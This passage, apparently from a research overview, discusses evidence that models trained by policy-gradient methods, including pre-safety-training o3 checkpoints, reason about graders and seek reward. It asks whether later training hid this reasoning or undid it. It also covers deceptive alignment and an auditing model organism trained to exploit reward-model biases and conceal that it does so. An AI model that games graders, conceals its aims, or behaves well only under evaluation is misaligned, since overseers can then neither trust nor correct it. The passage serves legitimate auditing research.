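These results count against the view that reward is at most a minor influence on models trained by policy-gradient methods, but they don't show that every such model seeks reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, since the same model might reason about graders when writing code but not in conversation. The o3 checkpoints were from before safety training, so the rates don't describe the released product. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning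 About Reward*, which covers the same model, one participant argues that later training did not completely undo the model's reasoning about reward. The participant says the biggest remaining question is how much of that reasoning the training undid and how much it only hid.

The experiments also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Hubinger and colleagues call an extreme version of the second case deceptive alignment. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that present models probably value approval for its own sake. Even so, such a model might learn to behave well only because graders reward it, and its good behaviour may not carry over to situations without a clear grader.

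Researchers can improve the tests by trying them on models whose goals they already know. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and conceal that it did so. Højmark and colleagues also validated their method on models with known targets. A method that misses a goal researchers trained into a model is unlikely to be reliable for finding unplanned goals.
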